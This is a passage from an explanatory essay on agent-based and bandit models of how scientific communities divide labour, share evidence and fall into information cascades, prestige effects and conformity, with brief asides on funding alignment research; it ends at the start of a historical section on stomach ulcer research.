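The mavericks did much better than the other groups. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten independents found both in 95% of runs, but took a median of 2,553 rounds, and ten followers never found both. Four hundred followers explored only 17% of the valuable squares, whereas 400 mavericks explored 90%. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the share explored by the whole group from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought this increase was too large for the ten mavericks to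 have produced alone, and inferred that mavericks lead followers to better areas. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the independents were strangely slow. The original independents had taken 6,075 rounds to find both peaks, while ten researchers who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, took 249 on average. The independents were slow because the code left them standing still 98% of the time on flat ground.

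The program had a different error in its rule for followers. It sent them to a visited square if that square was at least as high as their own, when it should have required a higher one. A follower alone on flat ground therefore took one step, went back to the square it had just left, and kept moving between those two squares for the rest of the run.

Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the simulations again with 100 researchers and 500 rounds. Mavericks still explored more of the valuable squares than followers did, 37% against 23%, but independents, who pay no attention to anyone else, explored 74%. Mavericks no longer helped followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them.

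Alexander and colleagues also tested a rule under which simulated researchers kept their distance from their neighbours and occasionally learned where the nearest peak lay. A hundred researchers, all following this rule, explored 99% of the valuable squares. The corrected figures therefore don't show that researchers should ignore one another, and good coverage didn't require a mixture of strategies. On more complicated landscapes, where the value of one choice depends on many others, copying other people's improvements made almost no difference to the final result. Alexander and colleagues doubted that anyone could know which kind of landscape a real science has.

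Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, found other problems with the original model. In the published figures, the followers hardly seemed to move, and she asked why any scientist would behave that way. Followers spent much of their time repeating work, although the model gave no credit for repetition. In addition, all researchers could see and move only one square at a time. Thoma compared this to an economist who knows one of Keynes's early papers but has not heard of his *General Theory*.

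She replaced the followers with "extractors", who look for untried approaches close to somebody else's best result. Her "explorers" look for untried approaches far from everyone else's. She also varied how far researchers could see and move. When that distance was one square, groups made up only of explorers did best for most of the search. With 40 researchers, explorers alone found 15% of the total value in the first 50 rounds, while an equal mixture of explorers and extractors found 8%.

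With a range of three squares or more, the mixed groups did best and the explorers alone did worst. Extractors could now learn of a distant success and move towards it. Mixed groups were also more reliable. With a range of ten squares, the standard deviation of results after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 points for groups with 40% explorers. When researchers could see and move across the whole grid, mixed groups still did best, but progress slowed because the extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

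Thoma's model supports mixing the two kinds of researcher better than the original does, although it uses the same landscape with two smooth hills. It also suggests that a community can't rely on individuals to produce the mixture. At a range of ten squares, each extractor found more than four times as much value as each explorer, so someone who wanted to make important discoveries would choose to extract. Thoma suggested that prestige and grants for novel work may draw enough people into exploring. If alignment works the same way, researchers whose careers depend on steady results will mostly extend methods that already work, and a funder who wants exploration will have to pay for it separately.

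## How can researchers who share their evidence still settle on the wrong approach?

In the landscape models, a researcher who tries an approach immediately learns how good it is. Real results are noisier, so a good method can fail the first few times and a poor one can succeed early by luck. Researchers who honestly pool all their results and reason correctly about them can therefore agree on the worse of two approaches. They may then stay with it because nobody is collecting evidence about the better one.

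Philosophers of science usually study this as a bandit problem, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learn about an option only when someone tries it. Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the name comes from slang for slot machines. A gambler with two machines, or "arms", wants to play the one that pays more often, but can only find out which one that is by spending money on both.

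The economists Bala and Goyal extended the problem to a group whose members see one another's results, and the philosopher Zollman applied their model to science in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) illustrates the model with doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, learns from her own patients' results and those her colleagues share, and switches drugs if the results change her mind.

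### How the model works

In the version that Zollman published in 2010, a researcher's belief about each arm is a beta distribution, a curve over all the success rates the arm might have. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape, and they work like a tally of remembered successes and failures. The researcher's estimate of the arm's success rate is α/(α + β). If she then sees n trials of the arm, of which s succeed, her estimate becomes

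(α + s)/(α + β + n)

A researcher with a long tally changes her estimate slowly, and one with a short tally changes it quickly.

In each round, everyone picks the arm with the higher estimate, tries it a fixed number of times, and updates on their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network. Nobody tries the arm that looks worse just to learn more about it. Zollman defended this assumption by arguing that jobs, grants and prizes reward current success. Even a researcher who cared about the long run might prefer to leave the exploring to a colleague, since she would see the colleague's results anyway.

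### An unlucky first round

Suppose arm A succeeds 50% of the time and arm B 60%, but Ana, Ben and Cleo don't know this. Ana starts with a tally of 2 successes and 2 failures for A, and 3 and 2 for B. Ben starts with 2 and 2 for A, and 2 and 1 for B. Cleo starts with 3 and 2 for A, and 2 and 2 for B. Each runs ten trials a round and shares the results with the other two.

In round 1, Ana and Ben try B. Ana gets six successes, as expected, but Ben gets only two. Cleo tries A and gets five. All three add 8 successes out of 20 to their tallies for B, so Ana's estimate for B falls from 0.60 to (3 + 8)/(5 + 20) = 0.44. Her estimate for A is still 0.50, so she switches to A, and Ben does too.

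| Estimates for A / B | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
| Ben | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.43 |
| Cleo | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.42 |

In round 2 all three try A and get 15 successes out of 30. Their estimates for B don't change, because nobody tries it. They will go back to B only if A does badly enough for its estimate to fall below B's. There was an 18% chance of that in round 2. If A keeps performing at its average, the chance drops to 5% in round 3 and below 1% in round 4, because new results change A's estimate less as its trials accumulate.

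Nobody has made a mistake in reasoning, because eight successes out of 20 is evidence against B. The outcome didn't require extraordinary bad luck either. Given Cleo's result, all three would have chosen A after any total of nine or fewer successes, and a total that low occurs about 13% of the time.

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben can't see each other's results, though both exchange results with Cleo. After the same first round, Ana's only evidence about B is her own six successes, so her estimate for it is still 0.60 and she keeps choosing it. Ben and Cleo choose A. If both arms perform at their averages from then on, Cleo sees enough of Ana's results to switch to B in round 5. Ben, who hears about B only from Cleo, switches in round 8. The missing connection keeps the group from abandoning B, the better arm, but Ben and Cleo spend several rounds on A first.

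### Sparse networks and stubborn researchers

Zollman's 2007 simulations used a simpler form of belief. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe them, every researcher knew that A succeeded half the time and believed that B's success rate was either 0.501 or 0.499. The true rate was 0.501. Each researcher started with a random degree of confidence that B was better and tried the arm they favoured 1,000 times a round. Trials of A gave no information about B in this version, so once everyone had chosen A, they could not correct the error.

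The gap between the arms is tiny compared with the noise. About 46% of the time, a batch of 1,000 trials of the better arm produces fewer than 500 successes, which counts as evidence against that arm.

Zollman compared three ways of connecting 3 to 10 researchers. In a cycle, each researcher has two neighbours. A wheel adds a central person who communicates with everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. He also tested every possible network of six people. Communities with more connections agreed sooner but were less likely to agree on the better arm.

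Zollman designed his 2010 simulations with the long neglect of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers in mind. The simulated researchers started with tallies drawn at random between 0 and 4, and Zollman checked after 10,000 rounds whether all of them had found the better arm. The networks ranked in the same order as before, with the cycle best, followed by the wheel and then the complete network.

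He then made the researchers more stubborn by raising the upper limit for the starting tallies. With a limit of 1,000, the networks ranked in the same order as before. At about 3,000, where an average starting belief about an arm carries as much weight as three full rounds of one person's experiments, the three networks did about equally well. Above that, the complete network did best, because its members no longer dropped an arm after one bad round and received enough evidence to correct their beliefs eventually. Stubborn researchers in a cycle received too little evidence to do so, and many of those communities still disagreed when the simulation stopped.

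Either restricting communication or having stubborn members could keep a community from abandoning the better arm, but combining the two delayed agreement for too long. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, in which researchers pursue different approaches long enough to test them and then reach agreement.

Anything that prolongs the variety of approaches also delays agreement. A community therefore has to trade speed against reliability, and the right balance depends on how much it loses by waiting and by being wrong. When a decision is urgent and either option would be acceptable, quick agreement may be worth an occasional error.

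### When does less communication help?

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model over a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and compared the cycle with the complete network. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better arm succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 trials makes the better arm look worse only about 5% of the time, so ten researchers who pool their batches will almost never be misled.

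Adding researchers also removed most of the cycle's advantage. With 100 researchers and the original gap between the arms, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Reducing the number of trials per round made the cycle's advantage larger.

Sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the options were nearly equally good, the community was small and each round produced little data. Zollman had written that the size of the effect would vary but the ranking of the networks would stay the same. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but they found no difference between the networks in most of the settings they tried.

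When the arms succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, a community that settles on the worse one loses an average of one success per thousand trials. In the model, people are most likely to choose wrongly when the arms are this close, which is also when the choice matters least. But real approaches might look alike in early experiments and turn out very different later. The model can't represent that, because each arm's success rate is fixed.

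Rosenstock and colleagues also found the practical advice odd, since it would have scientists share less exactly when good data are scarce. They preferred that researchers keep testing both theories, or agree on how much data it takes to rule a theory out. Both options let everyone see all the evidence.

They also checked a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers occasionally try the option that looks worse. The cycle did better when researchers did this 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they did it 35% of the time. If researchers explore enough on their own, there is no need to hide results from them. Both differences again shrank as the better option's advantage grew.

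Other critics changed the structure of the model instead of its settings. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2020) altered how Zollman's model represents the success of theories, the contact between scientists and how they choose what to work on. They found that whether connections helped or harmed was "highly context-dependent". They had already argued, in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, that nobody should treat such simulations as informative about actual science until they have passed tests like these.

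*An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which a theory is a branching set of arguments. Scientists explore a theory one argument at a time. When they discover an objection to an argument, they look for a reply before giving up the theory, and they compare theories by how many arguments they can defend in each. More sharing helped, or at least did no harm. When each research group worked on a single theory, groups that always shared with outsiders finished faster than groups that sometimes did, and were about as successful. Groups that never shared did worst.

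These scientists were harder to mislead than Zollman's because they responded to even one bad result by looking for an answer to it. But Borg and colleagues also used a looser definition of success, counting a run as successful if no theory had more people working on it than the best one, even if the community was still divided. Their results come from 100 runs of each setting, so small differences may be noise.

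The findings about communication therefore don't support a general rule. In *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025), a model of how opinions spread, moderately connected networks without tight clusters were the most likely to reach agreement on the truth.

### What survives the criticism

The case for transient diversity is stronger than the case for sparse networks. Rosenstock and colleagues observe that transient diversity is beneficial in all the models they discuss, including those where limiting communication does not help. Zollman now includes their qualification that diversity helps mainly with difficult problems, because people are likely to solve easy ones on their own.

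Huang points out in *Landscapes and Bandits* that landscape and bandit problems, though quite different kinds of search, carry the same risk. In both, researchers who always take the best option in sight can stop exploring too soon, and dense communication can make this worse. When Huang combined the two by adding noise to a landscape, the search often improved, because mistaken readings sent people to places they would otherwise have ignored.

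Zollman cites several experiments in which volunteers, connected in networks, searched for good solutions to an artificial problem. Groups sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's results, because they tried more varied solutions. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, one of these experiments found that less connected groups did better on the harder searches, as one would expect from the models. However, these findings may not carry over to research careers, which last decades rather than the minutes spent on a laboratory puzzle.

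In some simulations built on different assumptions, transient diversity is associated with success only under particular conditions, and it isn't always the main reason a community does well.

### Ways to keep variety, and what they cost

Some of the ways a community can delay agreement are flaws in reasoning. Confirmation bias, for instance, leads people to give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe. In a bandit model, mild confirmation bias improves the group's chances of settling on the better approach, because people stay with an approach through a run of bad luck.

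| What keeps variety alive | Why it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer connections | Misleading results reach only part of the community | Good results travel slowly too |
| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | People go on testing an approach after bad results | Strong forms can divide the community permanently |
| Distrust between groups | Each group discounts the other's results and tests for longer | Groups can polarise, and good work by distrusted people goes unused |
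| Companies that keep results secret | Everyone else has less evidence and so explores for longer | The companies gain most, since they see everyone's results |
| Funding for exploration | Some people get paid to test what looks worse | Much of the work will fail, and funders must decide how much to buy |

Most of these habits are poor recommendations even where they work, because nobody should ask scientists to reason badly or ignore their colleagues. At most, the habits might explain why real communities agree more slowly than Zollman's simulated ones.

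Separating teams temporarily is easier to defend. Before the Event Horizon Telescope project published its picture of a black hole, four teams made images from the data without consulting one another, each using its own method, and then compared them. The agreement between the images was better evidence because no team could have copied another's mistake. But all four teams were working towards the same goal, so separating them guarded against error within one project and did not help rival projects continue.

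Funding exploration comes closest to what a sensible gambler would do, which is to play the best-looking slot machine most of the time and occasionally try the other. A community can divide this work, with most laboratories on the favoured approach and a few permanently on the alternatives, while everyone shares all their evidence. Zollman explains that this won't happen without support because exploration is a public good. The person who tries an unpromising approach bears the likely loss, while the whole community gets the information.

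A funder who wants to correct this has to know which alternatives deserve testing, but experts often disagree about that. The funder can reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept the outstanding ones, and hold a lottery among the rest, so that researchers with an unfashionable project don't need to persuade a whole committee. Those researchers run a greater risk of having nothing to show for their work, so fairness may require longer grants or some other compensation.

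In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five influences on premature agreement: network density, community size, the strength of people's starting beliefs, how they learn, and weak ties between groups. They also conclude that cutting connections is only one option.

Researchers can also preserve variety by being less particular about whom they copy. Consider a model in which each approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice depends on several others. Many approaches can't be improved by any small change, and most of these are poor. Two communities of 100 researchers search for better approaches by making small changes to their own and, every few rounds, copying a colleague. In one community, everybody copies the best approach they can see, while in the other, everybody copies a randomly chosen approach that is better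 than their own.

The community that copies the best approach is ahead at first, but the other community usually ends up with better results. Its members spread over several decent approaches and explore variations on each before they agree. The first community gathers around the early leader and may never learn that a variation on a modest approach would have worked better. The difference is largest in densely connected communities, where everyone can see the same leader. The second community's advantage is less reliable when people copy in every round, because they then leave an approach before they have explored variations on it.

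This rule has an advantage over stubbornness, since nobody moves to an approach worse than the one they had. But it still leaves an incentive problem. In a mixed community, researchers who copy the best get good results early and later benefit from what the others discover, while those who keep the search broad do worse in the meantime.

### Newer models

Recent work pays more attention to what researchers share and how they judge it. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, dropped the assumption that everyone with the same evidence agrees about how good an approach is. For example, one climate scientist may want a model that predicts global averages and another may want one that simulates a single region, so they will rate the same model differently.

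In Michelini and Osorio's model, a community whose members had different standards did best when they communicated constantly and reported everything they had tried, including what they thought worthless, because one person's failure could be just what another needed. Under certain conditions, a moderate difference in standards left people more satisfied with their final approaches than uniform standards did. Sharing is less risky when standards differ because the same result doesn't lead everyone to the same approach. But Michelini and Osorio measured success by each researcher's own standards, so their result is less useful where a whole community has to solve one problem.

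*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates chemists who consider both the phlogiston and oxygen theories, with a degree of support for each. They can tell one another what each theory leads them to expect, how strongly they support it, or both. Sixteen chemists first saw solids lose mass when burnt, and came to favour phlogiston. From round 80, the solids gained mass. After a delay and a period of uncertainty, the chemists switched to the oxygen theory.

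In another experiment, the solids gained mass throughout. Eight of the chemists saw only the change in mass, and the other eight saw only the uptake of gas, for which both theories gave the same average prediction. When the chemists shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared their support for the theories, both groups favoured oxygen. Two groups can keep discussing their findings and still favour different theories if neither learns how strongly the other's evidence supports each theory.

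These chemists recovered from their early mistake because they kept receiving evidence whichever theory they favoured. In a bandit problem, that evidence would have stopped. The model of Hallgren and colleagues is therefore a better fit for researchers who interpret the same observations than for those who must decide which method to develop. Sharing support could also spread a mistaken preference in the same way as a correct one.

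*Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) is more relevant to the objection that only hard problems mislead people. In its model, researchers' decisions affect how much others trust them. This corrected early errors under some settings but worsened them under others. In the latter, a small early lead was enough to produce agreement on the wrong arm, and the error persisted even when the arms' average rewards differed by as much as 0.20, a gap that would have made the choice easy in the original bandit model. So abundant evidence may not protect a community if people decide whose evidence to believe based on who has chosen what.

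### When the models predict premature agreement

A community is most likely to settle too early on a worse approach when several of these conditions hold together:

- Evidence about an approach arrives only when somebody works on it.
- Researchers choose whatever looks best now, and nobody pays them to keep testing the alternatives.
- Early results are too few or too noisy to separate the approaches, or people's trust in one another follows early choices instead of evidence.
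- Few people are producing results.
- News of each result reaches everyone quickly, and everyone judges it by the same standards.
- Starting beliefs are weak enough for one good or bad run to change most people's minds.

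## How can imitation and prestige make an approach popular without new evidence?

The researchers in the bandit models see one another's results. A student choosing a thesis topic often knows only which topics her older colleagues chose, not what evidence they had, or whether they had any. Their choices are still informative, so it is reasonable for her to take them into account. But if everyone does this, a whole community can follow two people who happened to be wrong.

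An approach can become popular without new evidence through what economists call an information cascade, in which people choose in sequence and rationally ignore their own evidence to copy those before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) developed the idea independently.

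### A cascade, step by step

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each forms a private impression of it, perhaps by trying it for an afternoon, and these impressions are right 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the impressions. Anyone who finds adopting and rejecting the method equally attractive tosses a coin.

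Suppose also that the method is good. Dana chooses first and follows her impression. Emil chooses second and can work out Dana's impression from her choice. If his own impression agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both take up the method | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) | 0.595 |
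| One takes it up and one rejects it | 0.7 × 0.3/2 + 0.3 × 0.7/2 | 0.210 |
| Both reject it | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) | 0.195 |

Farah chooses third. If Dana and Emil both took up the method, she knows that Dana's impression was favourable and that Emil's probably was. Even if her own is unfavourable, the method has a 57% chance of being good, so she takes it up. She would have done so whatever her impression, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was and also takes up the method, as does everyone after him.

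If Dana and Emil both reject the method, everyone else rejects it for the same reason. The probability that a wrong cascade has started after two people have decided is therefore 0.195.

If Dana and Emil make different choices, their impressions cancel out and Farah is in the position Dana was in. The chance that no cascade has started is 21% after two people, 4% after four and below 1% after six. The probability that a wrong cascade eventually starts is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

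In the cascade, researchers are wrong 25% of the time, only slightly less often than the 30% they would manage by ignoring one another. If they pooled their impressions and went with the majority, 11 researchers would be wrong 8% of the time, and 100 would be wrong less than once in 50,000 times.

The 25% figure depends partly on undecided people flipping a coin. If they always followed their own impressions instead, Emil's choice would reveal what he thought, and only about 16% of cascades would be wrong. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, points out that some overconfidence can help a group, because overconfident people act on their own evidence and others can then learn from it.

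Banerjee gives a more extreme example. A hundred people are choosing between two restaurants, and it is common knowledge that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's information cancels out hers, so he relies on the 51% and also goes to A, as does everyone after him. The second person loses nothing by ignoring his own information, but the people behind him cannot learn from it, a harm Banerjee calls a "herd externality".

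Banerjee mentions academics who work on "hot" topics as another example of following the crowd. He also considers an extra reward for the first person to choose correctly, much like the credit scientists get for making a discovery first. If the reward is large enough, it takes a bigger crowd to make people ignore their own information, but they may still do so eventually.

Keeping the first several people from seeing one another's choices can help more, because later people can then treat those choices as independent evidence. Another safeguard is to let the least senior people speak first. According to a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority.

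### Where cascades are likely in science

The 2021 survey also describes evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. In experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade, financial professionals followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. Other experimenters set up several separate online music markets where visitors could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. The songs' popularity rankings differed greatly from one market to another.

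Scientists publish their reasons, which the people in these models can't do. Scientists can also show more than a yes or no through their choices. If a researcher gives a new method 20% of her time, her colleagues learn that she has doubts about it. In most models where choices can vary this finely, cascades don't form. A student who must pick one laboratory, or a funder who must accept or reject a proposal, reveals much less. Cascades are therefore more likely among people entering a field, or funding it from outside, than among specialists who read one another's papers.

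Even specialists rely on other people's judgement outside their own area. Bikhchandani and colleagues observed in 1992 that few physicists can carefully examine the evidence for every major theory. They expected a theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters.

### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of a thousand people contains no more evidence than a cascade of three, because everyone from the third person onwards would have made the same choice whatever their own evidence suggested. A small amount of public evidence can therefore break even a large cascade.

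Suppose thousands of researchers have followed Dana and Emil in adopting the method, and someone then publishes an unfavourable report. Such reports are right only 60% of the time, so this one is weaker evidence than a single private impression. But the next researcher with an unfavourable impression now puts the chance that the method is good at 47% instead of 57%, so she rejects it. Researchers' choices again depend on their own impressions, so later researchers can learn from those choices.

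Occasional public evidence also makes a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated its probability after 1,000 people had chosen, assuming that private signals were right 75% of the time. It was 81% without public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and 98% with an average of ten.

This fragility depends on people understanding that the crowd has added no evidence. *Modelling Epistemic Systems* (Martins, 2018) simulates scientists who don't understand this. They choose between two theories and count a neighbour's choice as new evidence each time they see it, so their opinions harden. Some also run experiments, which always favour the better theory. Groups that preferred the worse theory survived unless a fairly large share of the scientists ran experiments. The better theory spread more easily when older scientists retired and people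 with moderate opinions replaced them.

### Following famous people

Suppose that Dana's impressions are right 71% of the time instead of 70%, and that everyone knows this. Emil and everyone else now follow her even when they disagree, so the group is right 71% of the time, down from 75% when she was no better informed than the others. It is sensible for each person to defer to her, but the group does worse because nobody after her reveals any evidence. The group would do better than before only if she were right more than about 75% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Dana "fashion leaders".

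Prestige also affects whose work gets noticed. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Merton studied how science distributes rewards, using interviews with Nobel laureates and the diaries and letters of scientists. He found that well-known scientists tend to get more credit than others for the same achievement. He named this the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. According to Bucchi's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, Merton also thought that a contribution attracted more attention when an eminent scientist introduced it.

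A small early advantage can grow into a large one. The definition in FORRT's glossary entry *Matthew effect (in science)* includes young researchers with prestigious fellowships, who get more credit and funding than others with comparable work.

Scientists usually regard the Matthew effect as unfair, even when they benefit from it. Strevens (2006) argues in *The role of the Matthew effect in science* that it allocates credit fairly. He had earlier argued, in work on the priority rule, that scientists should receive credit in proportion to their contribution to society. By that standard, a famous scientist could deserve more credit for the same finding if her record of reliable work let colleagues trust it and build on it sooner. This argument is weaker when her fame comes from a different subject, or from credit that should have gone to someone else.

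Rubin and Schneider show how credit can become unequal even when nobody's work is better. They simulated a network of 100 scientists in which newcomers tended to link to people who already had many links. Two scientists made the same discovery at the same time. The others heard about it one by one from the nearest person who knew, and credited whichever discoverer they heard about. A discoverer won the prestige if at least two thirds of the community credited her.

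The oldest members won most often because they had more links, so news of their work spread faster. Rubin and Schneider then divided the scientists into a long-established group and one whose members had mostly joined later. In contests between the two, the established group won 42.3% of the time, lost 16.7% and tied the rest. If the newer group was a small minority and scientists strongly preferred links within their own group, the newer group's disadvantage could last indefinitely.

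This also affected which research people chose. In another simulation, scientists were initially divided between two programmes in the best way, with 70 people in one and 30 in the other. Newcomers then chose a programme based on both its chance of success and how often people from their own group had recently received credit there. The community quickly moved away from the best division, although neither programme had become more or less promising.

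The simulation shows what could happen in a field but doesn't measure how often it happens. The two-thirds threshold is arbitrary, but a threshold of three fifths gave similar results.

In a prestige cascade, an approach grows because of the standing of the people who took it up first. Newcomers may treat a famous person's choice as evidence that the approach is good, or they may join because work on it gets noticed. Someone who joins for the attention may even believe that another approach is better.

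### Pressure to fit in

Around 1720, Charles Maitland, an English physician, oversaw a successful variolation, an early form of inoculation against smallpox. He knew the procedure worked but was reluctant to perform it in front of other English physicians. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) use his case to introduce a model of people who see and understand the evidence but still copy their colleagues.

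Their researchers face the bandit problem from the previous section and share their results with their neighbours in a network. Each also likes to do what her neighbours do. If a of her neighbours used method A in the last round and b of them used method B, she values the two methods at

A: k(a − b) + her estimate of A's success rate

B: k(b − a) + her estimate of B's success rate

The number k measures how much she cares about fitting in. She chooses B only if she thinks its success rate is higher than A's by more than 2k(a − b).

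Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time and A succeeds 50% of the time. Six of her neighbours use A and three use B. If k is 0.0005, she switches to B once she thinks it is more than 0.3 percentage points better. If k is 0.1, she switches only if she thinks it is more than 60 points better. The true difference is five points, so with the higher k, no realistic amount of evidence will persuade her.

In simulations with these success rates, ten researchers in randomly generated networks each ran five trials per round. When k was 0.0005, the whole community ended up using the better method in 96% of runs. When k was 0.1, this fell to 55%, little better than chance. Communities did worse when they had more methods to choose from. When k was 0.5, they found the best of three methods 34% of the time, the best of four 25% and the best of five 19%. Without pressure to conform, they still found the best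 of five more than 88% of the time.

Many of these researchers privately believed the other method was better. When k was 1, everyone used the same method in 99% of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16% of runs. Researchers who believed in the other method never tried it, so they produced no results that could have persuaded their colleagues.

The shape of the network also mattered. When k was 0.1, communities arranged in a ring chose the better method 87% of the time. Adding one central person connected to everybody reduced this to 57%. In a ring, someone on the border between the two methods has one neighbour using each, so the pressures cancel out and they choose based on the evidence. The central person has the most influence but also faces the most pressure. The model doesn't include people who have influence without much pressure, as real leaders may.

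Conformity did less harm when the better method had a larger advantage, because people were then more willing to break with the majority. It also did less harm when people often ignored the majority for a round and acted on their own beliefs. In fully connected communities, combining strong conformity with such rounds could even improve the outcome, because it kept beliefs varied for longer.

Zollman reached a more favourable conclusion about conformity in an earlier model. His simulated researchers each received one piece of private evidence at the start and could share only their opinions, so adopting the majority opinion was a way to combine many independent pieces of evidence. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, the researchers already share their data, so they gain little from also copying one another. Weatherall and O'Connor consider the general harm from conformity robust, but they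 treat most of the more detailed findings as possibilities that need further study.

### When is it right to defer?

Nobody can check everything, so deferring to others is often sensible. Farah's decision to join the cascade was sensible too, since the method still had a 57% chance of being good after she accounted for her own doubts. Justified deference differs from a cascade in how much evidence went into the choices being followed.

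If three researchers form their impressions separately and all three are favourable, the method has a 93% chance of being good. The chance is only 75% if a thousand researchers adopted it in a cascade that began with Dana and Emil. To judge a method by its popularity, an observer therefore needs to know how many of its adopters judged it independently.

People who follow a single expert need a reason to think she knows more about this question, such as a record of correct judgements on similar ones. It also matters whether different evidence would have changed her choice. An expert who has compared several methods and would have dropped this one after poor results is a good guide. If she adopted it because her supervisor did, following her amounts to following the supervisor.

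### Signs that people are copying

The models imply different patterns for fields that grow because of evidence and for fields that grow because of imitation.

| What to look at | Evidence | Information cascade | Prestige cascade | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When people join | After strong results | After other people join | After famous people join | After their close colleagues join |
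| Reasons newcomers give | The main results, or experts who have checked them | The number of people who chose it | The names of its supporters | Public reasons that differ from private views |
| Response to a modest piece of bad news | Small if earlier evidence was strong | Many newcomers reconsider | Small unless the leaders change course | Beliefs change more than behaviour |
| Treatment of rival methods | Researchers test them under similar conditions | Few people try them | Good results from unknown researchers get little notice | People who believe in them don't use them |

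Famous researchers often join a field when its results are improving, so timing alone may not show whether others followed the researchers or the results. Specialists may also hear about results months before publication, so they can seem to join before there is any evidence. Comparing similar results from famous and unknown laboratories is more informative. If only the famous laboratory's result brings people in, prestige is probably part of the explanation.

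Newcomers who can't describe the evidence may be relying on someone who has studied it rather than copying blindly, but they should at least be able to explain why that person is in a position to know. If many newcomers name the same two or three people, the field has fewer independent supporters than its size suggests. Confidential surveys can also help, because people under pressure to conform may share views in them that they won't share in public.

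A field's response to bad news is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the earlier evidence was. Researchers with excellent evidence should barely react to one disappointing experiment, but researchers who are conforming to their peers may not react either. In the cascade model, each person chooses only once, so bad news can affect only people who have yet to decide. Established researchers also have skills and careers that make it hard to leave, whatever first drew them in. For interpretability, the choices of new students and funders after a setback are therefore more revealing than whether senior researchers leave.

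When communities with the same evidence and similar needs make very different choices, local imitation is a plausible cause. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of tonsillectomy, which doctors once performed routinely on children without good evidence. In 1938, regional rates in England ranged from half to three times the national rate, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain the variation.

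A fair test of a rival method requires people who know how to use it, a comparable amount of effort, and a measure of success that doesn't favour the popular method. Without such a test, the popular method's lead is poor evidence that it is better. The lack of a test doesn't prove that people are copying, though, because researchers who share all their evidence can also abandon a rival after a few unlucky results.

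## What happened in past research bandwagons?

Historical work since 2010 suggests that the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers was not lost to one misleading result. It is the standard example of a good theory lost that way, and Zollman had it in mind when he built his 2010 model. The histories of cancer genes, Alzheimer's disease and neural networks are also less simple than the lessons people draw from them.

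### Stomach ulcers

In the usual account, doctors in the early twentieth century had two explanations for ulcers, stomach acid and bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined the stomach linings of 1,180 people and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that doesn't reveal the spiral bacteria responsible for ulcers. Researchers then dropped the bacterial theory and worked on acid for three decades.

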